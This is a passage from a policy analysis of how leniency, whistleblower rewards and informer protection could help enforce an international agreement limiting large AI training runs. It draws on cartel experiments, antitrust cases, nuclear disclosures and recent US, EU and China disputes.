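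The sanction, S, must be large enough to induce confession but small enough not to deter participation. In the worked example, with a 40% chance of exposure, any sanction between $625 million and $4.67 billion satisfies both conditions. With a 5% chance of exposure, the minimum rises to $5 billion, which is above the maximum, so no sanction satisfies both.

Weak enforcement raises both limits by the same factor. If governments carried out only three sanctions in ten, it would take a larger sanction to make confessing worthwhile for an offender, but an innocent member would also be less likely to suffer it. Whether any suitable sanction exists therefore depends on how well the body catches offenders and avoids mistakes. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after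 five years of serious effort, so an AI body that started earlier might struggle to do either.

The formula assumes that staying outside costs nothing, which doesn't fit the draft agreement well. Under Article VI, non-members would have trouble getting chips, and the trade threat that Goldstein and Salib propose would add to the cost of refusing. If staying outside cost a country $100 million, the ceiling in the example would rise from $4.67 billion to $6.33 billion. A powerful supplier could therefore get countries to accept heavier sanctions by making refusal more costly, though countries that joined under pressure might be less willing to enforce the rules.

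The other assumption is that whoever joins also bears the sanction. In the draft, states join but some measures fall on developers. If a government counted only half of a developer's loss as its own, it would accept a sanction twice as large on the developer. The possibility of military action would make states less willing to join. A state that feared a mistaken attack on a $50 billion data centre would, on these figures, join only if the risk were below about one in 180. Article XII may increase that fear because it lets a single state act before the Council has reviewed the evidence.

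### Keeping a chip supply after confessing

Article IV is the closest the draft comes to a rule on confession. A state that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it and report it to the technical body, which has to approve before the run can resume. The duty falls on states, and the article doesn't promise a lighter penalty for reporting. Article XII requires protective actions to end once an offender has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, whether it confessed or was caught. The whistleblower article protects individuals but doesn't offer developers immunity. No other AI proposal is known to let a developer keep its chip supply in return for confessing.

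Under a fairly simple leniency rule, a developer would lose its presumption of approval for new chips for, say, three years if the technical body discovered a breach. If the developer reported the breach first, it would keep the presumption, provided that it deleted the forbidden model and accepted closer monitoring. If several parties committed the breach together, only the first to report would qualify for leniency. A developer that acted alone would have to report before the technical body had evidence against it.

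Chips could be delivered in instalments, so that a developer that stopped cooperating would lose the next one. Similarly, anti-doping authorities can reinstate the suspended part of an athlete's ban if the athlete stops cooperating. The number of chips could also vary, as it did between countries under the Diffusion Rule. For example, a developer that confessed late might keep half its allocation.

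The United States has shown that a government can attach conditions to chip sales, but its policy changes also show how hard it would be to give developers the predictability that Hammond thought leniency needed. Within about a year, Washington issued and withdrew the Diffusion Rule, blocked sales of the H20 chip and then allowed them again, and allowed sales of better chips in return for a share of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that the administration might use export licences as leverage in deals with private companies. A developer that confessed to keep its chip supply could reasonably wonder whether the government would later ask for something else.

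The technical body also couldn't make a firm promise by itself, because either Council member could veto its decision and the exporting country could refuse a licence under its own law. The agreement would have to bind all of them in advance, for example by barring vetoes and licence refusals based on a breach the developer had already reported. China might accept such a clause for its own developers. The United States would find it harder to accept, because it would be giving up a tool it uses for many other purposes.

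If an AI body couldn't collect fines, it might sell access to chips to fund the reward that Spagnolo recommended for the first party to report. Article VI of the draft agreement lets the Council cap total chip production each year, which would make the right to buy chips valuable. If the agreement also divided that production among developers, which the draft doesn't do, the technical body could take an offender's share, sell it to developers that had kept the rules, and use the proceeds to reward the first party to report.

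## Detection and the race to report

A cartel member may fear that the enforcer will find the cartel or that another member will confess first. These risks are d and r in the inequality for when confessing is better than staying silent. A new AI body would probably find few breaches by itself, so the value of leniency to it depends on whether fear of betrayal can lead violators to confess even when they have little fear of inspectors.

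Hammond tells a story about a cartel meeting with an empty seat. Any member who suspects that the missing man has gone to confess has to decide quickly whether to confess too, because only one member can get leniency and it may already be taken. But Hammond thought leniency could cause this panic only if the members already saw a genuine risk of detection.

A company's own staff can put it in a similar position, because individuals can apply for leniency too. In Hammond's example of the secretary and her boss, the boss might confess because the company has fired him, and the secretary might confess because her career has stalled or because a relative has persuaded her that she could face charges. Hammond said that individuals applied less often than companies, and he judged the individual programme by how many companies it frightened into applying. An AI developer that broke the rules alone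 would also risk being reported by its employees.

### A price-fixing game with informers

The two fears are hard to separate in real cartels because enforcers are always looking for cartels to some extent. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008), the economists Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues separated them in a laboratory experiment. They had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play competing firms in anonymous pairs. In each round, both players chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged 3, the competitive price, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. But a player who dropped to 7 while the other stayed at 9 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. Players received €1 for every 200 points, and each pair had an 85% chance of staying together for another round.

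Two players formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. In one version of the game, this was legal. In the others, a cartel had a 10% chance of discovery in each round, and each member of a discovered cartel paid a fine of 200 points. Members could also report the cartel, either secretly before they saw each other's prices or openly afterwards. With fines only, a member who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a sole reporter paid nothing and the partner paid 200, but if both reported, each paid 100. With rewards, a sole reporter also received the partner's fine.

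| Version of the game | Pairs with a cartel in an average round | Chance per round that a member reported a cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antitrust law | 96% | Reporting not possible | 4.92 |
| Fines only | 58% | 9% | 5.35 |
| Leniency | 26% | 51% | 4.85 |
| Rewards | 23% | 94% | 3.97 |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone. About 70% of the players who undercut a partner under leniency also secretly reported the cartel, and pairs seldom formed a new cartel after that. With fines alone, close to 40% of convicted cartels re-formed immediately. But the average price under leniency was about the same as with no antitrust law, because the cartels that survived charged more.

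Prices came close to the competitive level only with rewards. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed them. Many had apparently formed the cartel to betray their partner and collect the reward. Pairs could have taken turns reporting and shared the rewards, but none did. This supports Spagnolo's case for paying the first party to report, although he was also one of the experimenters.

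Without leniency, the option to report helped cartels. Players whose partner had undercut them reported openly in 29% of cases, even though they also had to pay the fine. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option in Rome, average cartel prices fell from 5.03 to 3.55, so the threat of a spiteful report seems to have deterred partners from undercutting each other. An AI agreement that required developers to report breaches but offered them nothing for doing so might let partners in a joint breach use the same threat against each other.

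### High fines and no inspectors

In a second experiment, the same economists varied the size of the fine and the chance of discovery separately. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) compared eight versions of the game, played by 256 students in Rome. Four came from the first experiment. The other four raised the fine to 1,000 points and cut the chance of discovery to 2% or zero, with and without leniency.

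Leniency deterred cartels even when discovery was impossible. With a fine of 1,000, players tried to form a cartel about 26 percentage points less often when leniency was available. Raising the chance of discovery from zero to 2% reduced attempts under leniency by only another 3 points, which could have been chance, although the rate at which pairs formed cartels fell from 9.1% to 4%. Cutting the fine to 200 while raising the chance of discovery to 10%, which kept the expected fine at 20, increased attempts by 9 points. When leniency was available, players seemed to care more about the fine they would face if their partner reported them than about how likely the authorities were to find them.

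Bigoni and colleagues explained this through the amount of trust that a cartel needs, and the payoffs of the game show how it works. Suppose a pair has agreed to charge 9, and one player thinks the other will either keep to the agreement or drop to 7. If the partner is loyal, loyalty earns the player about 1,200 points over the expected life of the pairing. Undercutting earns about 863, since both go back to the competitive price afterwards. Loyalty is therefore worth 337 more. If the partner undercuts, a loyal player earns 20 in that round instead of the 171 that both would earn at a price of 7, a loss of 151. With β as the chance that the partner is loyal, loyalty pays when

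β × 337 > (1 − β) × 151,

so the player has to be at least 31% sure of the partner. Now add leniency and a fine of 1,000, but no chance of discovery. A loyal player whose partner reports pays 1,000, whereas two players who both report pay 500 each. Misplaced loyalty costs 500 more than before, or 651 in all, and the player has to be 66% sure. With a fine of 200 the figure is 43%.

These results count against Hammond's view that leniency needs a genuine fear of detection, at least when offenders have accomplices. But the game left out much of what discourages confession. Every report led to a conviction, so e in the inequality was one. The reporter owed no damages and faced no reprisal. The players were strangers with little money at stake, and the higher fine was more than twelve times the extra profit from a successful cartel in a round. Fines also deterred some players even without leniency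 or any chance of discovery, which the theory doesn't predict. Bigoni and colleagues suspected that hearing cartels were illegal was enough to deter them.

Two AI developers that had pooled chips for a forbidden run would be in a position like the players'. An AI body with few inspectors might still make each afraid that the other would report, if it could check reports and governments reliably punished the developer that kept quiet. If governments acted on only three findings in ten, a fine of 1,000 would become an expected fine of 300, and the trust needed to keep quiet would fall from 66% to 47%. Developers that had worked together for years might easily trust each other that much.

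### What an AI body could find by itself

An offender acting alone has no partner who might report it first, so detection matters more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking what developers do with large numbers of chips. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use, for example. These still need substantial research before states could rely on them. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. An AI body could start using these much sooner.

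Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also allows any member state to request an inspection of a suspected site. If the Executive Council approves the request by consensus, the country to be inspected must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year, and it shares the choice of inspectors with the requesting state. Because the United States and China both sit on the Council, either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

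Inspectors also need to know where to look. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to depend mainly on its members' intelligence services, because no international body has had an adequate intelligence service of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency has cameras, sensors and seals at declared sites around the world, but Baker and colleagues point out that it has often learned of violations from national agencies. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea's undeclared plutonium production and Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment as examples.

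An AI body would therefore have little control over d. A developer would have to guess what foreign intelligence services knew and whether they would share it. A service might keep quiet to protect a source, or its government might prefer to use the information in private bargaining.

This also makes it hard to decide when a confession comes too late. US prosecutors can compare an application with what they already know. If an AI body refused leniency whenever any member state had evidence, developers could not predict whether they would qualify. The body could instead count only evidence it had already received. But then a government that had caught one of its own developers could withhold its evidence until the developer had confessed.

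### Employees, suppliers and cloud companies

When a developer commits a breach alone, the best substitute for an accomplice is somebody who helped with the work. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in developers' papers on well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a breach. A hidden data centre needs builders, guards and maintenance staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and people in finance and procurement. Hiding it well can involve even more outsiders. For example, a developer that put a data centre underwater to avoid detection by satellite might have to hire one of the few companies that have built an underwater data centre.

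Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reports is

r = 1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%,

about the same as the 25% in the earlier worked example. If only 20 people know, r is 2%. A developer could therefore protect itself by dividing up the work so that few people understood its purpose. The number of insiders may also shrink as AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, although a developer could try to remove that behaviour. Doing so would bring in more people who knew what was going on.

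Rewards and protection would work by raising each person's chance of reporting. If that chance rose from 0.1% to 1%, the probability that at least one person reports (r) would be 18% in a group of only 20.

An AI agreement could also make cloud providers liable for forbidden runs on their chips but spare a provider that reported a run before the developer did. The provider would then have a reason to report first, much as a member of a cartel does. It might still hesitate to report a large customer, and a developer that used its own data centres would have no provider to report it.

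Some employees could expose a breach without knowing that one had occurred. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees compare a developer's declarations with what they know of their own work. The developer would load the relevant records onto a computer in a room that both sides had secured. The employee would read them while representatives of both sides watched without being able to see the screen, and could then report anything false to the AI body. An engineer who had never heard of a forbidden run might still notice that a declared project had used far less computing power than the records claimed.

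### Paying antitrust informers

In July 2025 the Antitrust Division and the US Postal Service began offering money to individuals who report antitrust crimes. An informer can receive 15% to 30% of the criminal fine if the fine is at least $1 million. The rewards rely on the Postal Service's legal power to pay for information, so the crime must have affected the Postal Service in some way.

The first reward, of $1 million, came in January 2026. It went to a person whose information led to bid-rigging charges over online auctions of used vehicles, according to *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech by Glad, the acting head of the Division's criminal enforcement. The payment shows that the offer is real, but one case is not enough to predict how many more cartels the programme will uncover.

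Glad argued that rewards strengthen corporate leniency by adding a second race to report, between the company and anyone inside it. A company could once spend weeks deciding whether to confess, but he warned that it could now lose its chance at leniency before it had decided. He thought the second race mattered most when competitors fixed prices through software, because engineers, data scientists, product managers and sales staff could all see what the software did. A forbidden training run would also involve many kinds of staff.

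Specialists disagreed about rewards long before the United States introduced them. When GAO interviewed 21 of them for its 2011 report, nine said rewards could help detect and deter cartels, while 11 said they could hinder enforcement. An employee who hopes for a share of the fine has a reason to go to prosecutors instead of the company's compliance staff, so the company may not learn of the offence in time to report it. Once prosecutors have the tip, the company can apply only for the less certain Type B leniency, and if it believes it has lost the race, it may say nothing. A jury may also doubt a witness who stands to gain from a conviction.

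Glad was defending his own programme, which is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on corporate applications. The laboratory results don't settle the matter either, because the rewards went to the cartel members themselves, not to their employees. Rewards make it riskier for companies to stay silent, which should encourage them to confess, but they also make leniency less predictable, which should discourage them. The first effect is likely to be larger if a company can still get good terms after an employee has reported it.

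An AI body could try to limit the conflict with a grace period, as the Justice Department did in a 2024 pilot programme for other corporate crimes. A company that came forward within 120 days of receiving an employee's internal report could still qualify for the most lenient treatment, even if the employee had already gone to the Department. An AI body would need a much shorter period, since a forbidden run could finish within weeks.

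### What an AI body could offer an informer

Immunity would matter most to people who had worked on the forbidden run. Under Article IX of the draft agreement, each state sets penalties for researchers who do banned research, and Scher and colleagues think these may have to be severe. Article X forbids states to prosecute or otherwise punish whistleblowers for reporting, but doesn't specify whether an engineer who reports a run could still be charged for working on it. US individual leniency is meant to remove that risk. An AI body couldn't remove it alone, so member states would have to promise in advance not to prosecute people who reported first.

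Article X requires the technical body to maintain confidential, anonymous reporting channels, and a state that reveals a whistleblower's identity without permission violates the agreement. But the article also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The draft doesn't explain how to reconcile these rules. If an American or Chinese engineer reported a breach that their own government had ordered, that government might soon read the report, and the details could reveal who wrote it even without a name.

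Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control, so that employees can make first contact safely. Ordinary secure internet connections don't protect someone whose computer is bugged or whose office has cameras. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the developer couldn't tell who had reported something during the interview. A developer might leave out the people who knew most or send impostors, but the real employees who did go could report that too.

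Article X requires member states to offer asylum, travel documents and a secure route out to people who can't safely stay in their home country, and to their families. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has no comparable protection for informants against their own governments. As precedents, they cite a 1949 US act that allowed the country to admit up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 US act that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. It isn't clear that reporting an AI violation would entitle someone to refugee status under the 1951 Refugee Convention, which might need to be amended or supplemented.

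Paying whistleblowers is the most contentious incentive. In their notes on the draft, Scher and colleagues say that states could do so, but they worry that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Article X provides for "incentives" without mentioning payment. Baker and colleagues are more willing to use rewards, and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. They suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the claim, because rewards can attract false accusations.

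An AI body with no fines to share could pay an informant a fixed sum once it had confirmed a breach. In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced a partly similar scheme, a separate programme for fraud that pays an initial award for tips that lead to criminal charges. The sum might have to be large, because a leading AI researcher can earn more than $1 million a year and might never work in the field again after reporting a breach.

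### When reporting is treason

The worry about paying people to betray their countries is most serious when a state backs the breach. A government that orders a secret training run will probably classify the work, and an engineer who reveals it may be charged with espionage or treason. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre, told a British newspaper about the country's weapons programme. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and took him back to Israel, where a court convicted him of treason and espionage. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

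An international agreement could at least give whistleblowers legal protection. Under Article X, a state that imprisoned a whistleblower would violate the agreement, and contracts that forbade people to report violations would be void. But the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself. National laws that protect AI whistleblowers would do little to help someone whose own government was the offender.

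The government would also control most ways of reaching insiders. It could restrict the project to a few vetted people, keep them under surveillance, and keep them away from interviews. Baker and colleagues accept that whistleblower programmes work much less well without the inspected side's cooperation, and they doubt that incentives would overcome a determined effort to keep staff loyal and divide up the work. Foreign intelligence services can operate without that cooperation, but the home state would regard an engineer who talked to one as a spy.

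Some people would report a breach anyway, perhaps because they thought the model was dangerous. People like Russia's doping whistleblowers might care less about a reward than about having a safe way out and an organisation with the power to act on what they said. WADA lacked that power when Stepanov first wrote to it.

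## When the home state protects the developer

After an insider tells an AI body about a breach, the developer's home state can still strongly influence the outcome. It can lower e, the chance that anyone carries out the sanction, by keeping suspects and evidence out of reach. It can also punish whoever confessed, which raises R, what that person still stands to lose after leniency.

In the worked example, reprisals at home raised the sanction needed to make confessing worthwhile from $625 million to $1.125 billion. If the home state's resistance also cut e from 1 to 0.3, the sanction would have to exceed $3.75 billion, six times the original $625 million.

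### Keeping people and records at home

A state extradites a suspect (hands him over for trial abroad) only on terms it has accepted. Most extradition treaties cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. That requirement protected Ian Norris, a former chief executive of the British company Morgan Crucible, whom American prosecutors accused of fixing the prices of carbon products. In 2008 Britain's highest court ruled that price-fixing alone had not been a crime there at the time. Britain extradited Norris in 2010 only on charges of obstructing the American investigation.

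Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. The Division first obtained an extradition on an antitrust charge in 2014, when Germany handed over Romano Pisciotti, an Italian accused of taking part in the marine hose cartel. German police had arrested him at Frankfurt airport on his way home. Germany's constitution would have stopped it from sending a German to the United States. Chinese law also bars the extradition of Chinese citizens, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

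An AI agreement could remove Norris's defence by requiring every member to make it a crime to conceal a large training run. It could also borrow a rule from the treaty on aircraft hijacking, under which a state that won't extradite a suspect must pass the case to its own prosecutors. This rule might work against a developer that had deceived its government, but if the government had ordered the run, its prosecutors would have little reason to try to win a conviction.

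Governments can also forbid companies to give evidence to foreign authorities. Several of these "blocking laws" grew out of a uranium cartel of the early 1970s that the Canadian government had helped organise. When American investigators and the reactor maker Westinghouse sought records of the cartel, Canada and Australia prohibited their disclosure. A British law of 1980 went further and let British companies recover part of the damages they had paid in American antitrust cases. The only company US prosecutors charged was Gulf Oil, an American firm, which paid $40,000 for a minor offence. Much of what outsiders knew about the cartel came from documents leaked to an environmental group in Australia.

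China's restrictions apply across industries. Under a 2018 law, nobody in China may give evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval. A 2021 law also requires approval to give foreign courts or enforcement agencies any data stored in China. A Chinese company that wanted American leniency would therefore need Beijing's permission to supply records held in China. Unless an AI agreement granted that permission in advance, a developer might be unable to confess legally without first telling its government.

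A government that classifies information can withhold it for reasons that outsiders can't check. For years, Chinese accounting firms refused to show American regulators their files on Chinese companies listed in New York, saying in part that the files might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law to expel companies from American stock exchanges if regulators could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the regulators reported full access.

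Two weeks before that agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of staying. Whatever their motive, leaving could also help them avoid future inspections. A government might similarly open its commercial AI companies to inspectors while moving its most sensitive work elsewhere.

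### Reprisals against enforcers and informers

In 2025 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor and several of its judges over cases involving Americans and Israelis. The sanctions froze any US assets these officials had and barred them from entering the country. An AI body's inspectors and judges might face the same if they acted against an American developer.

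Informers are easier for the home state to punish. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at Roche in Switzerland, gave the European Commission documents showing how the company kept competitors out of the vitamin market. Roche worked out who he was from papers the Commission had passed on. Swiss police arrested Adams when he next entered the country, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. A Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage and gave him a suspended sentence. The Commission fined Roche, but the European Court of Justice later held the Commission partly responsible for what happened to him.

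Adams had reported an abuse of market power rather than a cartel, and he was an employee acting alone. A company that confessed would have more to lose. Its government could cancel contracts, delay permits or withdraw subsidies without mentioning the confession. An AI agreement could forbid such reprisals, but the company would struggle to prove why it had lost a contract.

### The Chinese vitamin C exporters

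European companies led the vitamin cartel that Rhône-Poulenc reported in the 1990s. Chinese producers later took over much of the vitamin C market, and in 2005 two American buyers sued them for fixing export prices. According to BNN Bloomberg, the defendants included North China Pharmaceutical Group and its manufacturing unit, Hebei Welcome.

The exporters argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and in 2006 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) told the trial court the same. It described a system in which exporters agreed on prices through an official chamber of commerce. The chamber then checked each export contract and stamped it if the price was high enough, and customs officers stopped shipments without the stamp.

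The trial judge was not persuaded. China had told the World Trade Organization in 2002 that it no longer managed vitamin C exports, and some of the chamber's own statements described the coordination as voluntary. In 2013, after the other exporters had settled, a jury found against the two remaining defendants. The court tripled the damages and ordered them to pay about $147 million.

An appeals court threw out the award in 2016, holding that American courts had to accept a foreign government's account of its own law if the account was reasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in 2018. The Court held that judges owe such a statement "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*. They can consider how clear and well supported the statement is, what purpose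 it served, and whether it fits what the government said before.

By then the case had become a dispute between governments. The Trump administration supported the buyers, while MOFCOM's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Ministry of Commerce* (2018) supported the exporters. Howe's *Opinion analysis* (2018) notes that the justices did not decide whether Chinese law had required the price-fixing. They sent that question back to the appeals court.

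In August 2021 the appeals court ruled for the exporters again, by two votes to one. This time it weighed MOFCOM's statement alongside the other evidence, and still concluded that Chinese law had required the exporters to agree on prices and quantities. Since they could not have obeyed both countries' laws, the court dismissed the case on grounds of international comity, the respect courts give to another state's authority. The plaintiffs lost their $147 million award after 16 years of litigation.

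No exporter is known to have sought leniency. A company that expected MOFCOM's statement to protect it saw no penalty to escape, and confessing to a voluntary conspiracy would have contradicted its own government. But the protection was slow and uncertain, and the exporters that settled early paid for conduct that the court later excused.

A government would find it harder to use this defence under an AI agreement. China risked at most a trade complaint when it admitted that it had required price-fixing. A government that admitted ordering a forbidden training run would be confessing to its own breach of the agreement, so it would be more likely to deny the run or refuse to discuss it.

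### Why governments stopped protecting price-fixers

Other governments came to share the American view of cartels. In the 1990s Japan objected when the United States prosecuted a Japanese company, Nippon Paper, for price-fixing meetings held in Japan. By 2010 Japan had its own leniency programme, and its officials raided car-parts makers in the same week as American and European investigators. Three British citizens in the marine hose case returned from the United States to plead guilty in a British court and served their sentences in Britain. The European Commission fined the vitamin companies €855 million in 2001, in addition to what they had paid in America.

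A government loses little by giving up a cartel, because its own consumers and businesses are usually among those paying the inflated prices, and it can collect fines. Export cartels are the exception, because foreigners pay. The United States has exempted some of its own export cartels from antitrust law since 1918, as long as they don't harm trade at home. The vitamin C exporters' prices brought money into China from buyers elsewhere.

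An advanced AI model is more like an export cartel, since the home state would get much of the commercial and military benefit while other countries shared the risk. But AI is a harder case, because a government that gave up a powerful model could fall behind a rival that kept one. It might therefore protect its developer even if it would have preferred both countries to stop. Japan faced no such security risk when its car-parts makers stopped fixing prices while companies elsewhere carried on.

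### American pressure on European regulators

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies. Later that month President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on those companies. The European Union nevertheless fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million in April and Google €2.95 billion in September. In December the United States imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen digital regulation, and four campaigners against online hatred and disinformation.

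The conflict grew in July 2026. Stanciuc reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) that members of Congress wanted a formal investigation of two European laws, including the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest online platforms can favour their own services. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under that law. The next day, as Superville and Binkley reported in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), Trump announced the investigation. He predicted a substantial tariff on the EU and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". A Google spokesman thanked the administration for its engagement.

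Trump had used the same threat against taxes on digital services. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a proposed 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new ones. Tariffs like these would mostly hurt European exporters outside the technology sector, giving them a reason to lobby against the next fine.

The threats of 2025 didn't stop the Commission from fining Google again, so e remained well above zero. But even uncertain protection can keep a company from confessing. If it thinks its government has an even chance of getting a penalty reversed, it expects half the sanction. None of these disputes was about limits on AI training, which both governments might treat as more important than search results or app stores.

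### Chinese orders against European investigations

In April 2026 China's cabinet issued regulations against what it considers the wrongful application of foreign states' laws outside their borders. According to China Services Info, nobody may enforce these foreign measures or help to enforce them. The government can put foreign organisations and individuals that promote or help carry out the measures on a "malicious entity list", and Chinese citizens and companies can sue those involved in enforcement. The South China Morning Post reported that the European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of "vague language and wide discretion".

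China first used the regulations on 15 May, to protect Nuctech, a state-owned maker of security scanners, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech* (2026). The European Commission was investigating whether foreign subsidies had given the company an unfair advantage in Europe. The Justice Ministry objected that the EU had demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. MOFCOM announced that no organisation or individual could carry out or assist with the EU's measures.

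In August the Justice Ministry issued a similar order over the Commission's investigation of JD.com, an e-commerce company that wanted to buy the German retailer Ceconomy. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) reported that the order applied to everyone, so JD.com could break Chinese law by cooperating, even if it thought that was its best chance of completing the purchase.

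European law offers a partial solution. If a company withholds information in a subsidy investigation, the Commission can decide the case on the facts it has, and the company may end up worse off than if it had cooperated. The Commission can do this because it controls access to the European market. An AI body that controlled access to chips could use the same rule, treating a refusal to produce records as evidence of a breach.

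China has also prepared for that kind of pressure. Another 2026 decree, which Paul Hastings describes, allows countermeasures against foreign organisations and individuals that disrupt or discriminate against China's supply chains. If an AI body asked a foreign chipmaker to stop supplying a Chinese developer, Beijing might use the decree against the chipmaker. Separate rules tightened control over technology transfers abroad and restricted leaks of research, according to Jennings in *Beijing asserts control over China’s offshore tech transfers with landmark law* (2026). A developer's confession about how it trained its model could conflict with those rules unless the agreement made an exception.

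### Breaking a rule the state has accepted

The United States never agreed to the Digital Markets Act, and China never agreed to the EU's rules on subsidies, so their resistance to those rules is weak evidence of how they would treat a breach of an AI agreement they had signed. China raised no comparable objection when CNTIC settled with the World Bank, whose rules Chinese companies accept when they bid for contracts it finances. Still, both governments now have legal and economic tools they could use against an AI body if they changed their minds about the agreement.

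China's response to a breach of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is more encouraging. The treaty had ended legal production of the gas CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some offenders. They said they had found far less illegal production than the scientists' estimates implied, but by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. The offenders were businesses making a cheap ingredient for foam, and the government had nothing to gain by protecting them.

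The Soviet Union behaved very differently when it broke a treaty itself. It was one of three governments that held the official copies of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, yet it secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, but Moscow denied it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

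A developer that deceived its government might therefore get no more protection than the Chinese foam suppliers did. If the government backed the breach, the AI body would have to persuade the government itself to confess.

### Could a state receive leniency?

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires the agency's Board of Governors to report a state to the UN Security Council if the Board finds that the state has broken its obligations over nuclear material. The statute contains no guarantee of leniency for a state that confesses. Even so, several governments have disclosed secret nuclear work, for different reasons and with different results.

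| State | What it disclosed | What prompted the disclosure | What the IAEA did | What the state gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1993 | Six nuclear weapons, already dismantled | Fewer military threats and the approaching end of apartheid | Examined sites and records and found no sign of hidden material | Greater trust abroad |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuge equipment, uranium and weapon designs | Sanctions, secret talks and an intercepted shipment | Found a breach, but reported it to the Security Council for information only | Relief from US sanctions and restored relations |
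| South Korea, 2004 | Small experiments with uranium and plutonium | A new duty to report and wider inspections | Expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of a breach | No referral to the Security Council |

South Africa changed its policy before it disclosed its weapons. President F. W. de Klerk's government took them apart before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so building them had not broken the treaty. It declared its nuclear material to the IAEA that year but did not reveal the weapons until March 1993. It then let inspectors visit former weapons sites and interview staff. Most sanctions on the country ended because of its political reforms, not as a reward for the disclosure.

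South Africa's G in the inequality had fallen close to zero because Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was over, and the government was preparing to share power. The government could confess without giving up anything it still wanted, as a member of a collapsed cartel can.

Libya had broken the treaty, and its disclosure looks more like a leniency application. It approached Britain and the United States in March 2003. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which showed how much they already knew. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It handed over equipment, weapon designs and evidence about the smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had also supplied Iran and North Korea. Libya thus exposed the other participants as well as itself,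 which is close to what antitrust enforcers want from a leniency applicant.

Libya's reward, however, came from the United States and Britain, not the IAEA. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Many of those sanctions concerned terrorism, which Libya had addressed separately, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear disclosure contributed. An AI body would likewise depend on its members to grant leniency if they controlled the penalties that a confessing state wanted to escape.

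Libya's later history also made the offer less attractive to other governments. In 2011 NATO bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government said that disarming Libya had been preparation for attacking it. Nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from a revolt, but a government considering a similar bargain would want to know how its partners would treat it years after it gave up its weapons.

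South Korea disclosed past nuclear experiments after their detection became more likely. In February 2004 it accepted the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access and required a fuller declaration within 180 days. In August it reported that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, not far below the level typical of weapons. It also disclosed that they had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. Inspectors had already asked to visit the laser laboratory and had found traces of plutonium elsewhere, so South Korea had good reason to expect them to discover the experiments.

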